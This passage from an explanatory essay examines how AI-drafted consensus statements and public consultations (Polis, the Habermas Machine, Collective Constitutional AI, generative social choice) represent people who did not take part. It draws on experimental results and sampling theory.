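Very few votes would prevent this if the software treated the voters as a group. If two carers formed their own group and both voted against A and for B, the estimates would be 0.25 and 0.75, and B would win by about 0.37 to 0.14. But clustering software groups people by broad patterns in their votes, so it would be unlikely to put two people in a group by themselves. If they joined a group of 100 in which everyone else liked A, the group's agreement with A would fall only to about 98 percent. The Computational Democracy Project itself cautions that scores can vary a lot with the choice of groups.

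Blair and colleagues make this their main objection to Polis and to Remesh, a similar platform that uses the lowest approval rate among the groups instead of the product. Both rely on one division of the participants, which may miss important disagreements. They propose comparing each comment's support among people who approved another comment with its support among those who did not, repeating this for every other comment, and averaging the results. A comment such as "I need a car to take a disabled relative to the shops" would then divide the voters even if the carers had no cluster of their own, but this would be one division among perhaps hundreds, and somebody would have to write the comment first. Their measures hold up better than the Polis approach when votes are missing, but those missing votes belong to participants who judged only some of the comments.

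Remesh makes absent groups easier to notice than Polis does, because its organisers typically name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding exercise. A council that listed "disabled residents and their carers" would see at once if nobody from that group had taken part. Polis identifies groups from the votes, so a group that casts none never appears.

### Rules that go on to train a model

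*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that applied group-aware consensus to a much larger affected public. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which experiments with public input into AI, asked Americans to choose rules for a chatbot and then trained a model on the result. Anthropic was already training its models on a *constitution*, a written list of principles. During training, a model compares possible responses against principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices shape how the final model behaves.

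The researchers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but not race, which the survey company did not track. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because trial runs without this filter had drawn a lot of spam. They judged that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. That figure is not very reassuring, because it leaves out 42 percent of the country, and hearing of a product is a much easier test to pass than having recently read about the technology and talked about it. People who pay no attention to AI may still have to deal with a chatbot when they contact their bank.

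Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, leaving 275 statements. The software found two opinion groups. The researchers then took statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

With only two groups, this gives a small minority little protection. If 2 percent of the people in each group strongly opposed a statement and everyone else agreed with it, it would score about 0.96, the highest score any statement received. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. These are good reasons, but without that breakdown the paper cannot show whether the chosen rules suited, say, older participants less well.

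The two constitutions differ in what they provide for people who could not vote. Anthropic's own list, written by a small team at the company, had four principles about avoiding harm or offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures, and one about choosing responses suitable for children. The public list, which came from a large public vote, has no counterpart to the principle about children. It asks for acceptance of people of all races and religions but never mentions non-Western people, although the organisers had put a statement about respecting their perspectives to the vote. The lists alone do not explain the difference, and the American adults who voted may have preferred more general wording.

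The public list served disabled people better than Anthropic's did. It included a principle favoring responses that are understanding of disabled people and accessible to them, which Anthropic's list lacked. On a standard test of social bias, the model trained on the public list showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's list in all nine categories, including disability. Anthropic later took a principle on respecting disability rights from this project and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

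A rule chosen by such a vote and built into a widely used model affects users in every country, along with people who receive letters or decisions that those users prepared with it, whereas a statement about the main street affects one town and its neighbours. CIP cited the technology's mass influence on how people work and communicate as a reason for seeking public input. That influence also makes it more serious when people's views are missing, and Huang and colleagues accept that their sample cannot represent everyone affected.

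Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training. According to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*, outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it. If the council drafted its main-street statement with a model trained this way, the text would reflect the choices of people who had nothing to do with the town, and neither the five residents nor the carer could tell how.

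### Revising and merging statements

The critiques that shape the second draft also come only from participants. If A won the first round in the main-street case, the shopkeeper could ask for a longer delivery window, and the revised draft would probably include one. An exemption for disabled people is likely to be requested only if one of the five thinks of it. Revision can therefore make a statement fit the participants better without addressing the carer's problem.

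One of the five might think of it, though, and then revision could help her considerably. Tessler and colleagues report that the first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts gave minorities more than their share. If the father alone wrote "What about people who can't walk from the car park?", his critique might have more than a one-in-five influence on the revision. But the extra weight goes to whatever the dissenting participants raise, and they could just as easily demand wider café terraces.

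Habermolt, the platform on which AI representatives deliberate for their users, is more open to late additions. Low and colleagues let any representative submit its own statement if it judges that an important position is missing. All the representatives then rank the whole pool, and the Schulze method picks a winner, which can change as the deliberation goes on. A carer who joined late could therefore propose an exemption through her own representative. Until she joined, she would depend on another user's representative to notice the gap, and the winner would be the statement most agreeable to those already taking part.

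Tessler and colleagues imagine scaling the process up to 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. Each table agrees on a statement, the system looks for common ground within clusters of ten tables, and a last round merges the ten results. They favour this arrangement partly because people can inspect the statements at every level, whereas nobody can easily check a single text drawn from 1,000 opinions.

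The arrangement can also leave participants unrepresented, as if they had been absent. If 20 of the 1,000 regularly drive a disabled relative and the organisers seat everyone at random in tables of ten, about 17 tables will have exactly one such carer. If her table's statement leaves out her point, it doesn't reach the next round. Seating the carers together would produce two tables whose statements include the point clearly, but each statement would then probably be the only one of ten in its cluster to include it, with the same odds of the point being left out.

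Repeated merging can also let a minority win. Suppose six votes out of ten decide the outcome at every level. A view held by six people at each of six tables, in each of six clusters, would prevail in the final statement with only 216 of the 1,000 supporting it. The organisers could catch this by asking all 1,000 to rate the final text, but that check would still leave out the people who never had a seat.

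## What experiments show about people left out

Researchers have rarely asked people to rate a group statement that a model drafted without their views. Bakker and colleagues did so by hiding some participants' opinions from the model, and Fish, Gölz and colleagues did so in *Generative Social Choice* (2023) by showing finished statements to new people. The Habermas Machine experiments were much larger, but everyone who said whether they agreed with a statement had contributed an opinion to it.

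### Hiding opinions from the model

In the main evaluation by Bakker and colleagues, groups of five people wrote opinions on political questions. The model drafted some statements from all five opinions and others from only three or four, and nobody told the participants. The researchers originally hid opinions so that their training data would cover groups of different sizes, and later saw that the hidden opinions could help them check how the model worked.

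All five people rated every statement for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. A high-quality statement was clear and coherent and gave reasons for its position. For each statement drafted from fewer than five opinions, the researchers took the median agreement among people whose opinions the model had received and subtracted the median among the rest. This inclusion gap, calculated with medians instead of averages, was 0.47 points across all these statements, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.73. The gap for quality was only 0.10, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.25, so there may have been no difference in quality.

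People whose opinions were withheld from the model agreed with its statements less than other participants did, although they found the text about as good. Bakker and colleagues took this gap as a success. They had worried that people might like the statements only because they were sensible and well written, which a model could achieve while ignoring what the group had written. In that case, people whose opinions were withheld would have agreed as much as everyone else. Their lower agreement suggests that the model was fitting its statements to the opinions it received.

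For the people left out, the same 0.47 points is a loss. A system that responds to written views will usually serve the people who submitted them better than those who didn't. The quality ratings should also concern organisers, because a statement that suits outsiders less well may not read any worse. An official checking the main-street statement for clarity and good reasons would find no sign that it failed the carer.

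A gap of 0.47 is about half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree", but an average of this size can include large individual losses. The gap would be 0.5 if half of the omitted people lost one point each, or if one in eight lost four points and nobody else lost anything. Four points is what the carer loses in the earlier example when statement A wins over statement B. Readers cannot distinguish between these patterns using the reported average.

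The gap may also have been larger on contested questions. The 0.47 includes questions on which everyone in the group started on the same side, which were about half of the total. Leaving someone out probably matters less when the others already agree with her.

The omitted people also had no reason to feel left out. Their instructions said that an algorithm would combine all the participants' opinions, so they presumably rated each statement believing theirs had counted. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a group statement because they think it came from a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their view. Someone who knew nobody had asked her might therefore rate the same text lower.

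The experiment's most serious limit is who the omitted people were. The researchers hid opinions at random, so the omitted people differed from the others only by chance, and the omission itself can explain the gap. But random omission is a poor model of how people are left out in real life. Every participant was a UK resident from the same crowdsourcing site who had volunteered, written an opinion and stayed to rate the results. Bakker and colleagues suspect that their participants were similar enough to raise agreement overall.

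When one person is omitted from such a group, someone who remains often shares their view. If 30 percent of participants hold a minority view and the researchers hide the opinion of one person who holds it, the chance that at least one of the other four shares it is 76 percent. For someone whose situation only 2 percent of people share, like the carer, the chance is about 8 percent, and it falls to zero if the organisers recruit in a way that never reaches carers. The gap could therefore be much larger than 0.47 when a whole group with distinctive interests is missing, but the experiment cannot show how much larger.

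### Showing finished statements to new people

Fish and colleagues studied slates, which are short lists of statements, each statement representing a different part of the public. They ran two surveys on abortion policy in August 2024, reported in one version of their paper. In the first, 100 US residents described their views, typically taking 26 minutes. A procedure built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o turned their answers into five statements. The second survey showed these statements to 100 people who had not taken part in the first.

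These new raters fit the definition of absent stakeholders fairly well, since the slate was presented as representing US opinion and nobody had entered their views. They rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The midpoint was "well", so the scale leans towards praise. For comparison, they also rated five statements that GPT-4o had written after receiving all 100 answers at once.

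The best-known result is that 84 of the 100 new people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. After collecting the ratings, the researchers matched each person to one of the five statements, with exactly 20 people per statement, in the way that gave the highest average rating. They counted only each person's rating of the matched statement, so the result does not mean that 84 people liked the slate as a whole, or any one statement on it.

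| After matching | Researchers' procedure | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Worse than "well" (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

Much of the high score comes from the matching. The average rating across all ten statements and all raters was only 2.74, a little below "well". For example, suppose ten townspeople read two statements, one for closing the main street and one for keeping it open. Five people rate the first at 6 and the second at 0, and the other five do the reverse. Each statement averages 3, but the average is 6 when each person is matched to the one they prefer.

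The matching is still a reasonable way to judge a slate, because a slate is supposed to give each part of the public one statement that fits it. The limit of 20 people per statement makes the test harder, since if 60 people all liked the same statement best, 40 of them would have to be matched to something else. The limit helps explain why three of the five statements were nearly identical defences of legal abortion. The fourth opposed abortion in most cases, and the fifth supported allowing it in cases such as rape or danger to the mother's life, along with efforts to reduce the need for it.

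However, the result does not apply to a council that publishes one statement. The 20 people matched to the statement against abortion were very critical of the three statements that defended it. Publishing one of those three as the view of Americans would have badly misrepresented these 20 people, even though most of them may be among the 84 satisfied raters. The carer would be in the same position if the council published only statement A.

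With 100 people and five statements, the fairness condition that Fish and colleagues use protects only groups of at least 20. In the first survey, about eight people's favourite sample statement was one that allowed abortion in the first three months and restricted it afterwards. Their views were entered, but the final slate has no obvious counterpart to that statement. Five of the new raters would have been "exceptionally" represented by a statement from the comparison slate that banned abortion in all cases, but none of them felt as well represented by the statement they were matched to. A special concern held by 2 percent of the public would be shared by about two of the 100 raters, and the slate could fail them both with hardly any effect on the total.

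GPT-4o did almost as well without the researchers' procedure, at 78 people compared with 84. This suggests that the good result came more from matching people to one of five varied statements than from how the statements were drafted. The subject probably helped too, because Americans have argued about abortion for decades and the common positions appear many times in a language model's training data. A model drafting statements about one town's main street would have much less information about what absent people might want. The test cannot separate the effect of the model's training from the effect of the 100 answers, because both slates used those answers.

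Fish and colleagues recruited the new raters through the same survey platform as the original participants and matched both samples to the country on gender and on voting in the 2020 presidential election. Both samples were younger than the country, but neither included anyone under 22. A pregnant 17-year-old has a stake in abortion policy but could not have taken part in either survey. The high ratings are therefore evidence that a slate can suit absent people who resemble the participants, but they provide little evidence about people the recruitment could not reach.

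No one can calculate an inclusion gap from this study either, because the first 100 people never saw the finished statements. They might have given the same ratings as the new people, or higher ones. By contrast, Bakker and colleagues' figure of 0.47 measures the gap between included and omitted people, but it doesn't show how satisfied the omitted people were.

### What the Habermas Machine experiments measured

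Tessler and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether their system helps people find common ground. They measured agreement in a group by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. In three sets of experiments with 1,692 people, agreement rose by about eight percentage points on average after deliberation. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among other participants who only read and rated one another's opinions, without a group statement.

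In two thirds of cases, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This is a good result for them, but part of their approval may come from having changed their minds, and absent people did not go through the same process. If the father and the teacher come to accept a longer delivery window after two rounds of drafting, the final statement will suit their new views. A resident who shared their original view but stayed at home may find the final statement further from her own view than the first draft was.

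The shifts could be large. In 2023, 200 people recruited to mirror the UK population met online for three weekly one-hour sessions, in what the researchers called a virtual citizens' assembly. The share who wanted to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share in favour of encouraging national pride rose from 42 to 57 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The experiment did not test whether absent people would have moved in the same way if they had taken part. Supporters of deliberation can say that they would have, and that may be true.

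The assembly tested whether the earlier results depended on having volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and apparently they did not. The 200 people endorsed their group statements about as strongly as the earlier participants had, and their groups became less divided to a similar degree. This is evidence that the system works for people of varied backgrounds who take part. It doesn't show how the statements treat people who were left out, because each person judged statements drafted from their own group's opinions.

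With little extra work, the assembly could have shown how outsiders rate a group's statement. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, so the researchers could have asked each group to rate the other groups' statements. The raters would have been outsiders with known opinions on the same subject. Tessler and colleagues instead used the shared questions to test whether opinions in different groups moved in the same direction, and found some evidence that they did on five of the nine.

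In a different experiment, which compared the machine with human mediators, 155 people from outside the groups rated the statements. They judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. These ratings concern the writing and its faithfulness to the group, so an outsider could rate the main-street statement a perfect summary of five opinions even if acting on it would cut off her access to the pharmacy.

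Tessler and colleagues also measured how much weight the machine gave to minorities within the groups. They used software that turns a text into a list of numbers, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they drew a line between a sentence that answered yes and one that answered no, and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated what mix of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight in the first statements was 0.29, matching their share, and it rose to 0.36 after participants wrote critiques.

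These figures are evidence that the machine does not simply follow the majority. But the weights cover only the opinions it received, so an absent person's weight is zero by definition. A group statement could give its minority a generous weight of 0.36 even if everyone else who would have joined that minority never took part.

The method may also miss what matters to someone like the carer, because it places texts by how far they lean towards yes or no. Statements A and B both favour closing the main street, so they would probably sit close together on the line. The exemption for disabled passengers barely affects the yes or no answer, but it raises the carer's rating from 2 to 6. The analysis defines a minority as whoever took the less popular side of the question, so it might group the carer with a driver who just dislikes walking.

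In another of the experiments, 245 people in 50 groups critiqued a first statement and then ranked new ones, some drafted with their critiques and some with the critiques withheld. They preferred the statements that used the critiques. This confirms that the machine responds to what people add, as the hidden-opinion test by Bakker and colleagues had already suggested for opinions. But the critiques were withheld for the whole group, and the machine still had everyone's original opinion. The experiment therefore shows what a group loses when nobody's critiques are used, but it doesn't test what happens to someone like the carer, whose opinion was never entered.

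### Later studies

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the hidden-opinion test in 2025 or 2026, or a version that leaves out a whole social group. Tessler and colleagues' January 2026 review still relies on the 2024 experiments for its evidence on fairness. Newer studies have improved the drafting methods or tested related questions, mostly without asking people who were left out what they think of the result.

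*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up to the abortion study, presents a system that can build a slate from ordinary text without a special survey. In tests on drug reviews and comments about improving a city, the system did better than four simpler methods on satisfaction and proportionality. But the evidence is less direct than in the abortion study, because a language model predicted the satisfaction ratings from what people had written, and no new sample of people read the slates. The comparison is useful for choosing between methods, but it provides no new evidence about how absent people would react.

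*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also relies on a model's scores. It checks them against agreement ratings from 42 people who had written opinions on abortion. The match was fairly weak, although it improved when the model was given more of each person's opinion. If a model scores statements inaccurately even for people whose full opinions it has, its scores are a poor substitute for asking people who wrote nothing.

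In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), model-written summaries represented people less well if they thought their opinion differed from most Americans', even though their opinions had been entered. This gives some reason for concern about people whose opinions were never entered.

*The Empty Chair* (2025) describes another experiment, in which a language model put forward perspectives that were missing from a policy discussion among students. The students found the activity engaging and useful, though the study also raised the concern that it might misrepresent people or create a false sense of representation. The evaluation, a survey of the students and interviews with the facilitators, cannot settle that concern, because only the people whose perspectives the model supplied could say whether it got them right.

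*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes an older procedure that comes closer to what is needed. In the last step, organisers show the finished policy to a large, representative sample. People learn about the issue and how the policy was developed, then vote on each clause and on the whole text. The organisers report overall support and the lowest support in any demographic group. If they recruit new people for this step, the vote measures support among people who did not help write the text. In the main-street case, it could reveal the carers' objection if the sample included enough carers and the organisers counted them as a group.

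## When other participants stand in for the missing

Whether a sample includes any carers depends heavily on how its members came to take part. If organisers draw members at random, mathematicians can calculate how far the sample's choice is likely to be from what the whole public would have chosen. That calculation doesn't hold for most public consultations, because they are open to anyone who wants to reply.

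### How often a random sample misses a group

If a group makes up a share *p* of a large population and organisers draw *n* people at random, the chance that they draw nobody from the group is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because each draw misses the group with probability 1 − *p*.

| People drawn | Misses a 10% group | Misses a 2% group | Misses a 0.5% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 36% | 78% |
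| 100 | under 0.01% | 13% | 61% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 2% | 37% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 8% |

If 2 percent of townspeople regularly drive a disabled relative, a panel needs 149 members to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A panel of 100 has a 13 percent chance of including none. That risk adds up because a town has many small groups with concerns of their own. If it had 50 groups of this size, a panel of 100 would on average miss six or seven, and nobody could tell from the panel which ones.

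A panel can also include carers without hearing what carers need. A panel of 100 has two carers on average. If one looks after a mother who never goes out and the other has a husband who gets about well in a wheelchair, both may overlook the man who can walk only a few steps to the pharmacy.

### From the sample to the public

Even a good random sample can mislead, because a drafting system picks the statement that suits the people whose opinions it was given. Statisticians call this *overfitting*. It probably explains the 0.47-point gap in the experiment by Bakker and colleagues, since they chose at random whose opinions to hide.

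Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, works out how large a sample has to be to keep overfitting small. In the simplest version, the public has views on many yes-or-no questions. A decision-maker sees a random sample of individual answers and then chooses one set of answers on everybody's behalf. The score of that set is the share of people's answers that it matches. With probability at least 1 − δ, its score in the sample will be within ε of its score in the whole public, whichever of the available sets the decision-maker chooses, as long as

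|S| ≥ (c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Here |S| is the number of sampled answers, *c* is a constant, and *d* is the *VC dimension*, which measures how flexible the available choices are. It is the largest number of answers that the decision-maker could match perfectly, whatever those answers were. A very flexible drafting system needs a larger sample because it can find wording that pleases almost any five residents without pleasing the town. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the sample, and the size of the population does not appear in the formula.

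Suppose the council already has 64 draft statements and wants to estimate support for all of them to within 10 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. A standard statistical inequality shows that 393 randomly chosen people are enough. If a model wrote the drafts from those same people's opinions, the council would need more people or a new sample, because the drafts would be fitted to the people rating them.

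A bound of this kind applies to the average, so it protects small groups poorly. If everyone in town agreed with a statement except the 2 percent who drive a disabled relative, average agreement would be 98 percent. A sample that missed all of these carers would put it at 100 percent. That error is well within most tolerances, so the guarantee would hold even though the statement failed the carers.

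Fish and colleagues prove a related theorem for slates. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so they have it write each statement from a random sample of people. For a slate of *k* statements, a sample on the order of *k*⁴(*d* + log(*k*/δ)) people is enough to meet their fairness condition with probability at least 1 − δ, regardless of the total number of people. This requires people's preferences to have some structure. If opinions vary along three dimensions, such as social, fiscal and religious views, and people prefer statements close to their own position, then *d* is only 4. Without such structure, the number of requests to the model could grow exponentially.

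The procedure needs an opinion from everyone in the full group, even though the theorem seems to let a small sample represent any number of absent people. After the model writes a statement, the system predicts how well it suits each person in the group, sets aside those it suits best, and writes the next statement for the others. These predictions depend on each person's opinion, and the carer never gave one.

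### What justified representation protects

*Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (Kehne, 2026) deals with the harder case, where only a random sample's votes are available. It examines how many votes are needed to find a slate that is fair to the whole public, as judged by justified representation.

The definition assumes that each person approves of some statements and not of others. A slate of *k* statements satisfies justified representation if, for every statement *c* that is not on the slate,

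Pr(a random member of the public approves *c* and approves nothing on the slate) < 1/*k*

A slate of five statements fails if at least 20 percent of the public approve of the same omitted statement and of none of the five on the slate. A group that makes up 2 percent of the public can cause a failure by itself only if the slate has at least 50 statements.

When the council publishes a single statement, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 100 percent. The statement then fails the condition only if nobody in the town approves of it and everybody approves of some other statement. A statement that one resident liked and everyone else hated would pass. The condition therefore gives a minority no protection when there is only one statement, whether or not its members took part.

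Large groups are not guaranteed much either. Suppose 20 people out of 100 approve of an omitted statement, and one of them also approves of something on the slate of five. Only 19 people are then left without a statement they approve of, which is below the threshold of 20, so the slate passes. The stricter condition that Fish and colleagues use has the same gap, because a group no longer counts against the slate once one of its members has a good enough match.

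Kehne proves that a random sample of roughly *k*⁴ log(*m*/δ) people is enough to find a slate of *k* statements that satisfies justified representation for the whole public, where *m* is the number of statements to choose from and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Some electorates require a sample of at least the order of *k*³. The sample must grow this fast because longer slates require it to detect smaller differences. A slate always exists that leaves at most 1/(*k* + 1) of the public with a shared complaint, and the organisers must find one that leaves less than 1/*k*. The gap between these limits shrinks from 3.3 percentage points with five statements to 0.04 with 50. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so 50 statements could require a thousand to ten thousand times as many people as five. These are worst-case growth rates, and fewer people were needed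 when Kehne tested real votes on how to spend public budgets. But a slate long enough to protect the carers would still need a very large sample, and few people would read all 50 statements.

### How much worse a panel's choice can be

A council that wants a single statement may care more about how far a panel's choice falls short of the best one for the town. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, measure this by *metric distortion*. They place people and options in a space where the distance between a person and an option shows how much the person dislikes it. The social cost of an option is its total distance from everyone. A panel picks the option with the lowest total distance from its own members, and the distortion is

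(expected social cost of the panel's choice) ÷ (lowest possible social cost)

in the worst arrangement of people and options. A distortion of 1 means that the panel does as well as the whole public would have done.

In one example, ten people choose among three options whose social costs are 39, 49 and 101. A random panel of two picks the best option 40 percent of the time and the worst 38 percent of the time. The expected cost is 64.6, or 1.66 times the lowest possible. This ratio, called distortion, is at most 3 − 2*s*/*n* for any panel of *s* people that gives everyone in a population of *n* an equal chance of selection. Larger panels do much better. With *m* options, a uniformly random panel whose size is on the order of (1/ε²) ln(*m*/ε) brings distortion down to 1 + ε.

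*Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) finds something similar for committees that decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote. If a committee has three random members, the public disagrees with its decisions at most about 32 percent more than if everyone had voted, and this excess shrinks in proportion to 1/√*s* as the committee's size, *s*, grows.

These figures are averages over many draws. Caragiannis and colleagues note that an unlucky panel can make a choice worse by a factor of the order of the population size. They show that a selection method called Fair Greedy Capture limits the damage from any single draw. It gives every large enough cluster of similar people enough seats and everyone the same chance of selection. But the organisers must know in advance which traits make people similar.

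A result with low distortion can also be bad for a few people. In a town of 1,000, for example, 980 people might be at distance 1 from statement A and 2 from statement B, while 20 carers are at distance 4 from A and 1 from B. The total distance is 1,060 for A and 1,980 for B. A panel that picks A has a perfect distortion of 1, but the carers are four times as far from the result as everyone else. Meir and colleagues say that representing minorities is not one of their goals.

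### When people decide for themselves whether to reply

All these guarantees depend on participants being chosen at random. Kehne considers what happens when some people are more likely to turn up than others. Organisers can then hope, at best, for a result that suits the public with each person weighted by her probability of turning up. Someone half as likely to turn up as her neighbour counts for half as much, and someone who never turns up counts for nothing.

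Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed exactly how much error this causes. The difference between the average among people who replied and the average in the whole population is

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the population that replied. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much opinions vary and is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no question. Meng's *data defect correlation*, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between holding an opinion and replying, so it is zero if supporters and opponents reply at the same rate. The equation holds algebraically for any set of replies, provided people answer truthfully.

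If 10,000 people in a city of a million reply to a consultation, with ρ = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, then *f* is 0.01, the square root is about 9.95, and the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.5, or about 5 percentage points. If the city is evenly split, about 55 percent of the replies will be in favour. The 10,000 replies are about as accurate as a random sample of 100 people, which has a typical error of 0.5/√100, or 5 percentage points.

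The small correlation of 0.01 in this example reflects a barely noticeable difference in behaviour, with 1.1 percent of supporters replying compared with 0.9 percent of opponents. An analyst who treated the replies as a random sample would report 55 percent support with a margin of error of one point. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the problem that "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." If 40,000 people had replied in the same proportions, the margin of error would shrink to half a point, but the estimate would still be five points too high.

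Meng's example is the 2016 American presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to tell a large survey how they would vote. The correlation between supporting Trump and answering was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, are about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

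Nobody can calculate ρ from the replies alone, since everyone in the data replied. Meng could calculate it because the election revealed the true result. *Big data, big problems* (2021) recounts how Bradley and colleagues used official vaccination figures that year to check large surveys in the same way. No official record will show what share of a town agrees with a paragraph about its main street, so a council that wants to know has to ask people who did not reply.

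The same algebra applies to the inclusion gap. If "opinion" means agreement with the finished statement, the gap is Meng's error divided by 1 − *f*, which gives

inclusion gap = ρσ / √(f(1 − f))

In a consultation, ρ can rise because people who already like the proposal are keener to take part, and it can rise further because the drafting system fits the text to the participants. Only the second effect was present in the hidden-opinion experiment. Real consultations usually have both, which is another reason to expect gaps larger than 0.47.

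### Why weighting may not help

Polling companies try to correct for uneven replies by weighting them. If people over 75 make up 10 percent of the town and 5 percent of the replies, an analyst gives each of their replies a weight of 2, their share of the population divided by their share of the replies. This works well if the older people who replied think like those who didn't.

Weighting cannot work for a group with no respondents, since the analyst would have to divide by zero. It works little better for a group with very few. If one of 500 replies comes from someone who drives a disabled relative, and such people are 2 percent of the town, her reply gets a weight of 10, so anything unusual about her situation also counts ten times.

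Weighting can also fail in a way that is harder to notice, because the group seems to be present. In York, most disabled respondents supported the car-free streets. Giving disabled respondents more weight would have strengthened that majority and left the people who needed a car still outnumbered among them. Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) describes a version of Meng's election example in which the sample matches the voting public on every demographic trait. All the demographic weights are then 1, so weighting removes none of the error.

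Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a similar problem when they set quotas. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether quotas on some traits also balance a panel on a trait without a quota. They repeatedly drew panels of 40 from a pool of 1,151 people in the UK who had said how concerned they were about climate change. Then they calculated how many members would have to be replaced for a panel to match the pool on climate concern.

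| Quotas on | Average seats out of place |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random draw) | 3.8 of 40 |
| Seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| The same seven and party | 3.6 |
| The same seven, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

This was a favourable test, because party and climate concern are moderately correlated in Britain. Quotas on age, region and party would presumably do even less to include people who need a car to reach the pharmacy. A council that knows what the dispute is about can do better by setting a quota on that issue. For example, it could ask people when they sign up whether they, or anyone they look after, can get to the main street without a car.

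Weighting is also awkward to combine with a drafting system. The council could count the carer's predicted ballot ten times, but the model writes candidate statements from participants' paragraphs, and nobody has settled what it would mean for a model to give one paragraph the weight of ten.

### Who took part in real consultations

In February and March 2025, officials in Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could post ideas on Polis and vote on other people's. Jigsaw, a technology unit within Google, then used a tool called Sensemaker to sort the ideas into topics and report how much agreement each had. *Government Technology* reports that 7,890 residents took part over 33 days. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls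 it the largest town hall in U.S. history.

Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) puts the county's population at around 150,000, so about 5 percent took part. That is a remarkable turnout for a planning exercise, but it leaves the other 95 percent to be represented by people who chose to join in. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* describes the participants as about one in ten Bowling Green residents, which compares them with the city's population alone, although the whole county was invited. It gives totals for participants, ideas and votes, but does not break participants down by age, income or language.

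According to the National Civic League's *2026 All-America City Finalist*, shift workers, young adults and rural residents had been shut out of the county's ordinary public hearings, and the online process reached students and first-time participants. This is plausible, since people could vote from any device at any hour. But the total of 7,890 doesn't show who took part, and only comparing the participants with the county's population could show how much the mix had changed.

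The main finding was broad agreement. Apolitical reports that more than half of the 3,940 ideas had the support of at least 80 percent of those who voted on them. Some of this agreement is due to the method. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations and found that about 82 percent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Self-selection is less likely to have produced the agreement on its own. If 70 percent of the county supported an idea, supporters would have to be 1.7 times as likely as opponents to vote on it for its approval to reach 80 percent. That could happen, but the idea would still have majority support in the county.

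Small groups, however, may have little effect on an idea's level of support. A little over a million votes spread over 3,940 ideas averages about 250 votes per idea. If people who drive a disabled relative were 2 percent of the voters, they would cast about five of those votes, and an idea that all five opposed could still get 98 percent support.

The organisers' decisions and the software's design also affect who stands in for whom. Gelauff points out that organisers decide who hears about a conversation. The median conversation had 332 participants and lasted 11 days. Participants can see fewer than half of the statements that others submit, and the formula that Polis was designed to use from 2018 favours popular ones. Other things being equal, a statement with ten votes in favour has 121 times the priority of one with ten votes against. As a result, few people might see an unpopular exemption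 that a carer posted.

The British government has built a tool called Consult for more conventional consultations, in which people send written answers to set questions. Its first live use was on a Scottish Government consultation in 2025. The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reports that the themes it found changed little when experts reviewed them. The tool also sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, according to Horton (2025) in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*. Departments now have to join a waiting list, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) says a full rollout will follow in 2027.

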